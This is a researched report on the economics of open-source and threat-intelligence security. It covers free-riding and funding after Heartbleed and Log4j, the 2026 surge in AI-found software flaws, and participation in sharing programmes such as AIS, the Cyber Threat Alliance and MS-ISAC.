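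More contributors do not necessarily mean more scrutiny, because someone has to check each contribution. Judged by its number of active contributors, XZ Utils would have looked in better shape in 2023 than in 2021. The heartbeat code and the Log4j feature also came from contributors, and in both cases a small core team had to review them. A company that donates a feature adds to the shared code but may leave that code less well checked.

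The pressure worked on Collin because he had too little time for the project and nobody to share the work with. Regular pay for a second trusted maintainer would have removed much of his reason to accept a stranger. Money might still not have kept the attacker out, because a salaried maintainer can be deceived too.

### Who produces the value and who uses it

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, who estimated open source's value to its users at $8.8 trillion, also found that 5% of developers created 96% of that value. So a fairly small amount of money could reach the developers who create most of the value, if anyone knew who they were. Losing a few exhausted maintainers could also do a great deal of damage.

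Heavy users are also few. Most programmers download open-source Java libraries from a public store called Maven Central. *Why Irresponsible Users Put Open Source Security on Shaky Ground* (Bradbury, 2025) reports a finding by Brian Fox, the founder of the security company Sonatype, that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of the store's bandwidth. Bandwidth is a poor measure of how much a company gains from a library, and some of the traffic is waste, such as downloading the same file again after every small change. But the finding suggests that a small group of organisations could cover much of the cost.

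In *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2023) calls open source an impure public good. Its use is "somewhat rivalrous" because its maintainers have limited time. A company that asks OpenSSL's developers for free advice, for example, uses up an hour they could have spent on review. Sharma argues that companies neglect basic precautions when they use open-source code, then rely on an overworked community to repair the damage, most of which falls on the public. Sharma would have governments treat open source as critical infrastructure and make its other beneficiaries share the burden.

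Sharma's account of Log4j is more alarming than the Board's. It includes an estimate that nearly half of the world's corporate networks were successfully attacked within five days, but the headline of the news article behind this figure refers only to networks being targeted. The economic argument doesn't depend on the estimate, because the clean-up alone was enormously expensive.

### Ignorance, money and the difficulty of review

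Many users of Log4j didn't know they depended on it, which makes it harder to blame free-riding for its poor support. Software makers had put it inside thousands of other products, and there was no list of its users, so organisations had to search their own systems after the flaw was announced. Specialists had overlooked it too. A working group that kept a list of critical open-source projects was still discussing whether to add Log4j several days after the flaw became public. In that discussion, Wheeler (2021) noted in *Proposal* that a Harvard census of widely used software had put two other logging libraries at the top.

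Under the definition used here, a user can free-ride without knowing it. But a company that doesn't know it uses Log4j won't respond to an appeal for funds, so an accurate inventory of its software would do more to change its behaviour. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for OpenSSL's users. Marquess described clients begging for Henson's time, and large companies that built the library into products they sold and then asked for free advice on using it.

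OpenSSL may also not have been short of money in general. When the flaw became public, the foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Some clients offered to pay more, but that didn't help, because the developers put their day jobs, their families and OpenSSL itself ahead of contract work. More contracts would therefore not have produced more review in the short run.

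OpenSSL lacked steady money that wasn't tied to a customer's request. Marquess thought it needed at least six full-time people who didn't have to look for commercial work, and it had one. According to OpenSSL (2023), donations through the Linux Foundation paid for two full-time staff for three years after Heartbleed. So qualified people were available for salaried work that included general maintenance.

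Log4j's maintainers disagree about whether more funding would have helped find the flaw. In *Become a sponsor to Matt Sicker*, Sicker wrote that it might have come to light much sooner if sponsors had paid for deeper security audits. Christian Grobmeier said in an interview, The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, that better funding would not necessarily have caught it, and that he would rather see more of Log4j's users take part in its development. Each had some reason to take his view, since Sicker was asking for sponsorship and Grobmeier was defending a foundation that doesn't pay its developers. Their positions are also closer than they look, because a company that uses Log4j and assigned a security expert to it would in effect be paying for an audit.

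Perhaps nobody could have found these flaws at a reasonable cost. Marquess noted that multinational companies, government agencies and academic researchers had all missed Heartbleed for two years, although finding it would have made a researcher's reputation. He thought the mystery was why such things didn't happen more often. Both flaws passed a review, so review alone doesn't guarantee that flaws will be caught.

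Two teams found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, one of them while improving a testing tool. After Log4j drew wide attention, researchers reported four more flaws in it before the end of December 2021, and Grobmeier attributed several of the later fixes to the sudden number of people reading the code. No ordinary budget could have bought that much attention, but these discoveries suggest that the flaws were findable and that too few qualified people had been looking.

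Since then, AI tools have found flaws much faster than developers have fixed them. According to Zhou in *Open Source Security*, AI had found thousands of open-source flaws in a few months, and developers had fixed fewer than 5% of them. Zhou manages open-source funding at Amazon's cloud business and was arguing for more of this funding. The figure is probably low both because many of the reports were recent and because projects were short of staff.

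### Did users cut their own security work?

Underfunding is one of two possible failures. The other is that companies reduce their own security work because they rely on a shared library, and none of these cases shows that happening. The closest evidence is about writing code. Marquess noted that companies using OpenSSL didn't have to pay their own team of encryption programmers, and the Board noted that organisations had chosen Log4j over building a logging system themselves. Both choices were probably sensible. Evidence of harmful displacement would be a company that stopped checking such code, or never started, because it assumed that others were checking it. Companies that never examined OpenSSL may not have examined the software they bought, either.

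There is plenty of evidence that users put in little effort themselves. Sharma cites a finding that, more than a week after the Log4j flaw was disclosed, 30% of organisations had not started looking for it in their systems. Sites exposed to Heartbleed needed new certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity, because attackers might have stolen the old keys. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those that did, 14% kept the same key, which made the replacement useless.

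Reliance on the pool doesn't seem to explain this very well. Durumeric and colleagues emailed a random half of the network operators still responsible for vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5% of this group had begun to fix them, against 26.8% of the operators who hadn't yet received an email. All seventeen operators who answered a follow-up survey had known about Heartbleed and acted on it, but most had missed particular machines or didn't control them. These operators were not waiting for somebody else to protect them, although those who answered were probably more careful than the rest.

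In at least one case, a user's own work improved the shared software. Google depended on OpenSSL, and its engineers found Heartbleed, fixed the company's own servers that day, and told OpenSSL's developers eleven days later. With Log4j, the organisations that coped best already had good records of their software and staff who could act on new information. For them, the published fix and their own work each made the other more useful.

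Heartbleed also shows that a simple measure of a site's own security effort can be misleading. The flaw arrived in a new version of OpenSSL that security experts were encouraging sites to adopt because it supported stronger encryption. Sites that kept their software up to date were therefore exposed, while some that had neglected to update were safe.

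## Did the money that followed the disasters solve the problem?

Money from companies after Heartbleed helped make OpenSSL a much healthier project. After Log4j, companies promised far more, but some of the people involved say the companies didn't deliver all of it. In 2026 AI tools began finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, and the companies that build those tools became some of the main donors.

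### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

In April 2014, the month Heartbleed was announced, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund important but underfunded open-source projects. Ars Technica reported that thirteen companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, had each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. As others joined, the total rose to about $5.5 million by early 2015, according to eWeek (2015). The members shared a cost that none of them had been willing to pay alone, but companies that didn't join got the same safer software for free.

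The first grants went to OpenSSL, to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant computers, and to the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in agreement. OpenSSL got two full-time developers and an outside audit. In June 2015 the initiative gave nearly $500,000 to three more projects (Linux Foundation, 2015). The founders wanted regular reviews of which projects needed help, instead of appeals for money after a crisis (Linux Foundation, 2014).

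That didn't happen. The OpenSSL team later wrote that it had known the grant would be a "short-term interim measure". Vumetric's *Linux Foundation rolls bunch of overlapping groups into one* (2020) reports that in August 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative, which had relied largely on grants, into the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a new body that relies on membership dues. Sixteen months later a flaw became public in Log4j, a project that had three sponsors.

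### How OpenSSL changed

Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, measured OpenSSL's code and activity up to the end of 2019. Walden fitted one straight line to the months before a chosen date and another to the months after it, and then measured the gap between the two lines at that date. The equation is

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

where y is the thing measured in month t, c is the chosen date, D is 0 before that date and 1 from then on, and ε is the error. The jump is τ, β₁ is the earlier trend and β₂ is the change in trend. For activity, Walden set the date at April 2014. For the code itself the date was February 2015, when the team began a big clean-up after months of hiring and planning.

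| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted per month | 46 | 169 |
| People contributing per month | 7 | 21 |
| Size of the code, in statements | 113,341 | 101,081 |
| Automated tests of individual parts | 42 | 152 |
| Flaws reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–16, 7 in 2017–19 |

The jump in reported flaws was good news because people were mostly clearing out old mistakes. Only five of the 91 flaws found from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. From 2017 to 2019 the yearly count was about the same as in the four years before Heartbleed, but the average flaw was less severe (4.2 on a ten-point scale, down from about 5.5). Walden concluded that a low count may only mean that a project's members aren't looking for flaws.

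It's harder to say how much of this was due to the money. Publicity and new volunteers arrived at about the same time, as did new rules, including one from July 2014 that a core member must review every change. Google also ran its own automated tests on the code. The technique that found the flaw is recorded in sixteen cases, and it was always fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. Google's testing service found nine of the sixteen. Walden studied one project, without a comparison project, and only one developer agreed to an interview.

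Still, full-time staff very likely mattered. By December 2014, OpenSSL had gone from two main developers to four funded full-time ones, two paid by the initiative and two by donations. Marquess had asked for at least six. The code was still getting simpler at the end of 2019, after the initiative's three-year grant for two of the developers had ended.

OpenSSL then found a steadier source of income. Sponsors' gifts varied too much from year to year to hire people on, so from 2020 the project relied mainly on support contracts. Customers pay for technical help or for repairs to old versions that the project no longer repairs for everyone else. By August 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight full-time people, four times as many as the initiative had funded. OpenSSL got out of the free-rider problem partly by selling something it could withhold from non-payers. The OpenSSL Foundation,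 the project's nonprofit side, serves non-commercial users and can't do this so easily. In December 2024 it said it was spending its reserves and that its future income would come almost entirely from fundraising.

### Promises after Log4j

In May 2022 OpenSSF presented a ten-part plan at a meeting with US officials and asked for about $150 million over two years. OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released* announced first pledges of more than $30 million. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware were among the companies behind them, according to VentureBeat's *How much will it cost to secure open source software?*

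OpenSSF had not reached its goal by the following year. Brian Behlendorf, who ran it, said in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that the $150 million was an aspiration, worked out in about three weeks, and that the $30 million was never cash in hand. He had hoped that insurers and other new donors would join. He thought the main gap was in general security work that nobody's job requires, rather than in developers' pay, because most people who write open-source code do so for their jobs.

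Aeva Black, who led open-source security work at the US government's cybersecurity agency for two years, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that the companies' commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". Black said that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, several of the companies moved developers from open-source security to AI. Microsoft didn't dispute this but said it remained deeply involved. Google said it still invested substantial resources, and an Amazon director said the company was spending more than it had just after Log4j. None of the three replies included figures. Black also said the Trump administration was not following through on $11 million that its predecessor had pledged.

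The best-documented spending went through Alpha-Omega, which Google and Microsoft started with $5 million in February 2022, two months after the Log4j announcement. Alpha-Omega is an OpenSSF project that pays for security staff at the organisations behind widely used software, such as the Python programming language, and for audits of particular projects. Behlendorf said it raised $7.5 million in 2022. Google and Microsoft later gave another $2.5 million each, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF welcomes new members, veteran cybersecurity expert as general manager*. The fund's figures for its 2024 grants differ, with "nearly $6 million" on one page and "nearly $4.5 million" on another. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million.

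Germany's governing parties promised to support open source in their 2021 coalition agreement, and Log4j made the promise more urgent, according to the EU site Interoperable Europe. The publicly funded Sovereign Tech Fund opened in October 2022 and is now the main programme of Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. It pays for maintenance as well as new development. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* reports that it put over €23 million into 60 projects in its first two years. Applicants had proposed more than €114 million of work, about five times as much, according to No BS Bitcoin's *Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund Invested $25M to Support Free & Open-Source Projects*. NGI's *Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source Software Development* puts the agency's spending at around €19 million a year.

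Campaigners want the EU to copy the German fund. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter v5* (2026) calls for at least €350 million over seven years.

### Did grants displace other contributions?

Grants can crowd out other people's contributions. The closest thing to a test of whether these grants did is Domenech Burin's study of the Sovereign Tech Fund. The fund's grants raised both the number of changes people submitted and the number projects accepted. Neither would have risen if every paid hour had replaced an unpaid one, so crowding out was probably not complete.

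The grants had no significant effect on the number of contributors. They raised the number of new issues (reports of problems and requests for changes) but had no significant effect on the number that projects closed. Funded projects may have noticed more problems than they could deal with, or the data may have been too noisy to show an effect on closed issues.

Gifts can also change how recipients behave. In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, Annamaria Conti, Vansh Gupta, Jorge Guzman and Maria Roche studied about 100,000 users of GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code and people can sponsor individual developers. Developers who signed up for sponsorship increased their output, though signing up didn't guarantee money. Those who received money then did less community work, such as helping other users, but didn't write less code. Conti and colleagues suggest that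 payment may have weakened their wish to help for its own sake.

Medappa and Tunc's *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software* is more encouraging about maintenance, which sponsorship seemed to boost, although the most involved contributors asked and answered fewer questions.

None of these studies measured whether companies gave less because a government or foundation gave more. If a company had cancelled a donation when the German money arrived, the project's activity might not have visibly dropped. The evidence on what happens after a grant ends is a little clearer. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) cites an evaluation of one programme in which roughly 60% of projects continued development afterwards, though over half struggled to find the money to grow.

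### The flood of AI-found flaws

The CVE list, the public register of known software flaws, will gain around 100,000 records in 2026. It had gained 88,601 by 29 October, 125% more than by the same date in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. As with OpenSSL after Heartbleed, a rise like this mostly means that people are looking harder for flaws, many of which had probably been in the code for years.

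At first the main problem was junk security reports. A popular project used to get two or three reports a week, but by March 2026 some were getting hundreds at once, Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Many of the senders couldn't answer questions about what their tools had found. Stenberg stopped paying for reports of flaws in curl, hoping to remove the incentive to send junk, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

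Then the reports got better, but maintainers had to deal with far more of them. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) reports that Robinson dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group of organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The theory of best-shot goods predicts such duplication when searchers can't see one another's work, and here the maintainers have to read every copy.

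A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, said that understanding one security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, OpenSSL's 70 messages a month would take 35 to 70 hours to understand, up from about five to nine hours, not counting repairs.

### What AI companies and others have given

According to the Linux Foundation (2026), Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, and Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March 2026. Instead of money, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to a model that is very good at finding flaws, so that they can secure their own software. OpenAI followed with similar programmes.

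Part of the money pays for security engineers. Since May 2026 Alpha-Omega has placed 26 of them with eleven open-source communities, including those behind Linux, PHP and Rust. Each engineer works under contract to an organisation in that community, checking incoming reports and helping to write fixes. The six-month contracts have been renewed once. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* estimates that about 7,300 findings were "validated, triaged or remediated" in six months, but this figure is projected from two-week surveys and doesn't separate fixes from reports that were only checked. Drupal, a system for building websites, has better figures. Its funded engineers work alongside a volunteer team, and from June to October 2026 it issued 256 security advisories, more than in the previous two and a half years combined.

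Companies have also formed coalitions to speed up repairs. The security firm Chainguard launched Athena in mid-June, and the Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of that month. Both are too new to judge. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat started Lightwell in May with $5 billion behind it, 400 times the March grant. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to meet the needs of the company's enterprise customers, so much of that money supports something Red Hat sells. Such corporate totals may include spending already planned, but the difference is still a fair illustration of how much more firms will invest when they can charge for the result.

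In November GitHub and Microsoft reported on a pilot that did more of the work before contacting maintainers. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a repair. By 15 November maintainers had repaired 55 of the flaws and included 14 of the repairs in official releases, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

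Microsoft had similar results with Linux. Its researchers reported 59 flaws and developers accepted 38 repairs, according to *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). These rates are far above the "fewer than 5%" that Zhou gave for AI-found flaws in general. However, the projects in the GitHub pilot had already received support from a GitHub fund and were probably better prepared than most.

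### Help, or a burden passed on?

The donors say AI can repair the flaws it finds. Stormy Peters of Amazon argues that, with better tools and automation, the models can also solve the new difficulties they created. There is a good argument for reporting flaws even when maintainers are overloaded, since the flaws exist anyway and attackers can search with similar tools. Some maintainers have also become more positive about AI. Robinson says Stenberg has completely changed his mind about its value for finding flaws.

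Maintainers complain mainly about who does the rest of the work. A Netty maintainer in the GitHub pilot said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depend entirely on maintainers' limited time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the donors' own announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", although he also praised OpenSSF's practical support. After a crisis in October 2026 involving PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, Quintin (2026) argued in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that companies should supply both money and people.

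A report can help a volunteer or burden them, depending on how much of the work the sender has done. An unchecked finding takes the sender almost no effort and may take up an hour of a volunteer's time. A confirmed flaw with a tested repair leaves the volunteer much less to do. By this standard the GitHub pilot was real help, even though Microsoft used the occasion to announce a new security model. Giving organisations a powerful search tool is less certain to help, because they need staff to act on the results. Quincy Castro of Chainguard told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find flaws but were not equipped to fix them.

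### Whether the money fades and whether it reaches repairs

| Programme | Sum | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative, from 2014 | $5.5 million promised over three years | $1.8 million |
| OpenSSF's plan, 2022 | $150 million sought over two years | $75 million |
| Alpha-Omega, 2022 to March 2026 | over $20 million granted | about $5 million |
| Sovereign Tech Fund, 2022–24 | over €23 million invested | about €12 million |

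The money tends to arrive after a disaster, but it has not dried up afterwards. Alpha-Omega's grants alone average nearly three times what the Core Infrastructure Initiative's members promised per year, and they continued through the quiet years after Log4j. The largest ambitions did fade, and perhaps so did companies' willingness to lend their own staff once those people could do more profitable work on AI.

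More of the money now goes to repair work than before Heartbleed, when OpenSSL's customers paid mostly for features. But the need is growing much faster. The GitHub pilot took about two days of manual checking per project. If that means two days for one person, checking the 10,000 most important projects, which Alpha-Omega set out to scan in 2022, would take about 90 people working for a year. If it means two days for all seven researchers, it would take more than 600. Neither estimate includes the maintainers' own time.

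Some users also fail to install fixes that are already available. Robinson reports that in 2025, nearly four years after the Log4j flaw became public, the vulnerable version still accounted for 13% of the library's downloads. A safe version had been free that whole time, so more money for Log4j's maintainers would have done little for those users.

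## Do members of threat-sharing groups contribute or mostly take?

Members of voluntary threat-sharing groups mostly take rather than contribute. In a free US government programme, about 1% of participants submitted anything in 2017. A group of security companies that requires daily contributions seems to do much better, although its members collect threat data as part of their business and so have more to give.

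### What members submit and what it costs them

Members mainly exchange indicators, which are technical traces of an attack that others can look for in their own systems. An indicator might be an internet address that attackers used, the sender's address on a fraudulent email, or a short code, called a fingerprint, that identifies a malicious file. Members can also share context, such as who was probably behind an attack, and defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks it.

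The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the US programme, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). The department's inspector general, DHS OIG, reviews it every two years. According to its 2022 report, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, software flags submissions that may contain personal information, and an analyst removes anything unrelated to the attack. AIS then sends the indicators to participants' machines. Some ISACs and commercial products also pass them on.

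The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), the group for state and local governments, depends less on members deciding to report, because it collects data automatically from sensors and security software on their networks. In October 2026, its senior vice president Carlos Kizzee told county officials that its staff also help members under attack and alert all the others when they see something new.

To report an attack, a member has to notice it, remove personal details and put the report into the right format. Reporting also reveals that the member was attacked, which may worry customers or lead to lawsuits, and it gives rivals a free warning. Liu, Zafar and Au argue in *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013) that such reports often hurt a firm's profits, especially in a competitive industry like finance. Receiving other members' reports takes very little effort. AIS reduces the exposure from reporting a little,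 since CISA needs a private participant's consent before telling other agencies who sent a report.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

AIS began in 2016. It is free to join, and participants can receive indicators without submitting any. The yearly totals below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), except the 2016 indicator count, which is from DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

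| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | 0.2 million |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Only 2 of the 188 participants submitted indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. In its 2020 audit, DHS OIG called this shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information.

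The number of indicators is a poor measure of how much participants contributed. DHS OIG could not confirm CISA's figures for 2019 and 2020. The totals also add several feeds together, and at least in 2017 and 2018 the federal feed repeated everything in the feed for private participants.

One participant can also change the total greatly. In 2022, a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped, and the total fell by 92%. A security platform that passes on data from its own customers joined in March 2024. It supplied 89% of the public feed that year and 83% of the federal one, more than 4 million indicators to each. Without it, the 2024 total would have been at most 2.3 million.

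Some of the silent participants were probably not free-riding. A small organisation may be unable to detect new attacks and so have nothing to send. Others had practical problems. For the 2020 audit, DHS OIG asked representatives of 14 participants about CISA's support. Three reported technical trouble such as incompatible file formats, and three wanted training in using indicators and sending information back. CISA had no dedicated staff for AIS in 2017 and 2018, and the programme's manager spent half the working week on it in the first year and a fifth in the second.

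Still, the participants included federal agencies with their own security teams, and a White House memorandum had told agencies to take an active part. It's hard to believe that 186 of the 188 participants had seen nothing worth reporting.

Recipients had mixed views of the indicators. Of 17 participants interviewed for the 2020 audit, 11 said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do. Some received false alarms, and six had to add information from other sources. Five called the programme effective or helpful. When an internet address comes without an explanation, every recipient has to investigate it separately, and a shared pool should prevent that duplication.

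By 2024 AIS had about a third as many participants as at its peak. DHS OIG attributes the decline partly to CISA doing too little to recruit and keep participants. CISA says that commercial products now meet most organisations' needs and that users want context more than volume. These explanations are compatible, because if few participants contribute, the information is poor, and even a free service may not be worth connecting to.

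The fall may look worse than it is, because some federal agencies also receive AIS data through a shared service. But AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024.

*Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs* describes a computer simulation with more hopeful results. In it, free-riding makes sharing more volatile and less useful at first, but cost savings and a growing belief in the value of the information are likely to make the programme succeed later. AIS was also volatile, but it grew for four years and then shrank.

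### Fees without a duty to share

FS-ISAC, the finance sector's group, began in 1999 and had over 7,000 members by 2010. When Liu and colleagues studied it, it had five membership levels, from Core to Platinum, and members who paid more received more services. Sharing was voluntary, so a bank could pay for the highest level and receive everything it offered without reporting anything. Fees can pay for analysts, but they don't replace the information that analysts need from members.

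Liu and colleagues model this with two firms. Firm i has assets Aᵢ and spends a fixed fraction α of them on security. It divides this money between technology tᵢ and a membership fee fᵢ, and chooses what share sᵢ of its security information to report, from 0 to 1. The information it receives, rᵢ(fᵢ, Σs), depends on its fee and on the total that both firms report. A firm that reports more adds to what its rival receives, but bears the reputational damage alone.

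One paper concludes that under the usual membership rules, some firms will free-ride or nobody will share. It proposes that the group also sell insurance that compensates members for losses from attacks, and shows that this can lead firms to share as much as would be best for the group. If the scheme also redistributes the gains from sharing, every firm is better off joining. The paper tests the scheme only in a simulation.

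Their real-world evidence that members share too little is weaker. They point to the hackers who broke into Heartland Payment Systems, an FS-ISAC member, with an attack much like an earlier one on the retailer TJX. They think Heartland would have been more careful if it had known more about what went wrong elsewhere. But they also write that attacks of this kind were well documented and that experts had published plenty of advice on stopping them. If so, Heartland's main problem may have been that it failed to act on what was already known. Looking at publicized breaches also leaves out any that FS-ISAC's warnings prevented, since those would not have made the news.

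### A minimum contribution

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a nonprofit whose members are mostly companies that sell security products. It grew out of a 2014 agreement between the heads of two such companies. Members must contribute every day and can't pay to avoid it. "You have to actually give in order to receive," its head, Michael Daniel, told SiliconANGLE (2018). Palo Alto Networks, one of the founders, explains in *The Cyber Threat Alliance* that the rule exists because in many other groups, large companies supply most of the information and smaller ones mainly consume it, which can cause resentment.

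Under an early version of the rule, which Daniel described to Computerworld, a member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An indicator that the Alliance had not seen before was worth 5 points, and each piece of context about it was worth 10. A member could meet the quota with 2,000 new indicators and no context, or with 400 new indicators and two pieces of context for each. The scoring rewarded the background information that AIS participants found missing.

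In 2018, Alliance members shared more than 65,000 packages of threat information a day, or about 24 million a year, while AIS shared 4.4 million indicators. The comparison is rough because packages and indicators are different units, but the Alliance clearly didn't lack contributions.

The quota is probably not the only reason members contribute. Security companies already collect this kind of data as part of their normal business, so submitting it takes little extra work. According to a profile by the ISAO Standards Organization, the Alliance particularly wants new members that have threat data to offer. A school district could not meet such a quota and would have to leave. The Alliance has also argued, in AVAR's *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, that sharing directly helps a member's own business. Gal-Or and Ghose's model, in which firms that compete closely gain most from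 sharing, gives this some support. But the Alliance would hardly need a quota if every member were convinced.

A company could also fill its quota with routine finds and keep its most valuable discoveries for its own customers. Points depended on whether an indicator was new and how much detail came with it, which are easier to check than whether the indicator would stop an attack.

### Legal protection for firms that share

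The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects private organisations from liability when they share threat information according to set procedures, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, but IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), published that December by the inspectors general of several departments, gives the expiry date as 30 January 2026. After expiry, the act still covers information that organisations obtained under it beforehand.

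CISA officials expected AIS to receive fewer indicators without the law, though the agency said it had no immediate plans to close the programme. The law's liability protection applied throughout AIS's first decade, including the year when only two participants submitted anything, so fear of lawsuits can't have been the only obstacle. Even complete legal protection would not stop customers from losing confidence or rivals from benefiting. Still, without the protection, a company that shares willingly today might stop if its lawyers objected.

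### What happened when MS-ISAC began to charge

In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, and the remaining federal support ended that September, as NACo's *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reports. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that runs the group, spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep services going, and it introduced fees. CIS's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* gives these examples:

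| Member | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| One organisation with a budget under $25 million | up to $1,495 |
| One organisation with a budget over $1 billion | $29,995 |
| A whole state with under 1 million people | $175,000 |
| A whole state with 15 to 25 million people | $850,000 |

The smallest organisations can apply for a free first year. By June 2026, 254 of the 1,592 members in the lowest price band were receiving free or discounted membership, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Even if all 1,592 had paid in full, the group would have raised only about $2.4 million a year, roughly an eighth of its old budget. It therefore depends on larger governments, above all states that buy membership for every public body within their borders. Fifteen states had done so by June and sixteen by November.

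CIS says these statewide memberships cover close to 28,000 organisations, more than the group ever had when membership was free. That figure counts every organisation entitled to join, and by June only 2,895, or about one in ten, had joined through their state. These organisations don't have to pay a fee themselves, so cost can't be the only reason that so many local governments haven't joined. Some may not know that they are covered, and others may see little use for the service.

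The group lost about 70% of its members, but it seems to have lost much less of its data. In June it was still collecting data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and from nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, only slightly fewer than before. CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* calls the effect of the new fees on the group's threat information "minimal overall". CIS has an interest in saying so, and it had only just begun to remove the thousands of governments that had neither paid nor cancelled. Still, most of the members that left seem to have contributed little data.

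Leaving may therefore hurt them more than it hurts the group. Keeping a town out saves the group very little and leaves the town less safe. CIS's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ* describes a compromise. Anyone can read the group's advisories, usually within 72 hours of members receiving them, and some longer reports about two weeks later. Non-payers also get indicators that are no longer turning up in members' systems. They can learn from old attacks, but they may get a warning too late to stop a current one.

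Senator Mark Warner has proposed restoring the federal money, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). CIS has said it would then reconsider its prices, so part of the grant would probably crowd out members' fees. That might still be worthwhile if lower fees brought back governments that can't afford membership. State and local governments can also spend existing federal cybersecurity grants on membership, according to CIS's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, so each government can decide whether the group is a better use of the money than, say, another security analyst.

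The CVE programme, the public register of software flaws, nearly lost its only funder, the US government, in April 2025. A threat-sharing group can survive as a members' club funded by fees like MS-ISAC's, but the register would lose much of its value if it charged its readers. It gives each flaw a single number so that everyone can be sure they are talking about the same one, which only works if everyone can look the numbers up.

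### Does membership lower members' own security spending?

The audits and models of these groups do not show whether members cut their own security spending. In *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn asked whether each ISAC member invests too little and relies on the others, but left the question to later studies. The inspector general's audits of AIS counted participants and indicators, not security budgets. Liu and colleagues assume a firm's security budget is fixed, so membership can't change it in their model.

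Membership fees could reduce a member's other security work if its budget is fixed. A town that has $20,000 a year for security and pays $1,495 to join MS-ISAC would have about 7.5% less for everything else, even if it never relied on the group's warnings. This is realistic for many local governments, 73% of which named lack of money as a security concern in a 2024 survey. Free membership did not have this effect, though it may have encouraged members to rely on the group.

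Some services replace members' own work. CIS suggests that a government without a round-the-clock security team can use the group's staff after hours. A town that does this has less reason to hire a night shift, but it is probably safer than with nobody watching at night.

Shared indicators seem more likely to add to a member's security work than to replace it. A third of the AIS participants in the 2020 audit had to add information from other sources. Liu and colleagues note that shared information does little for a firm without security technology, and they treat the two as strategic complements.

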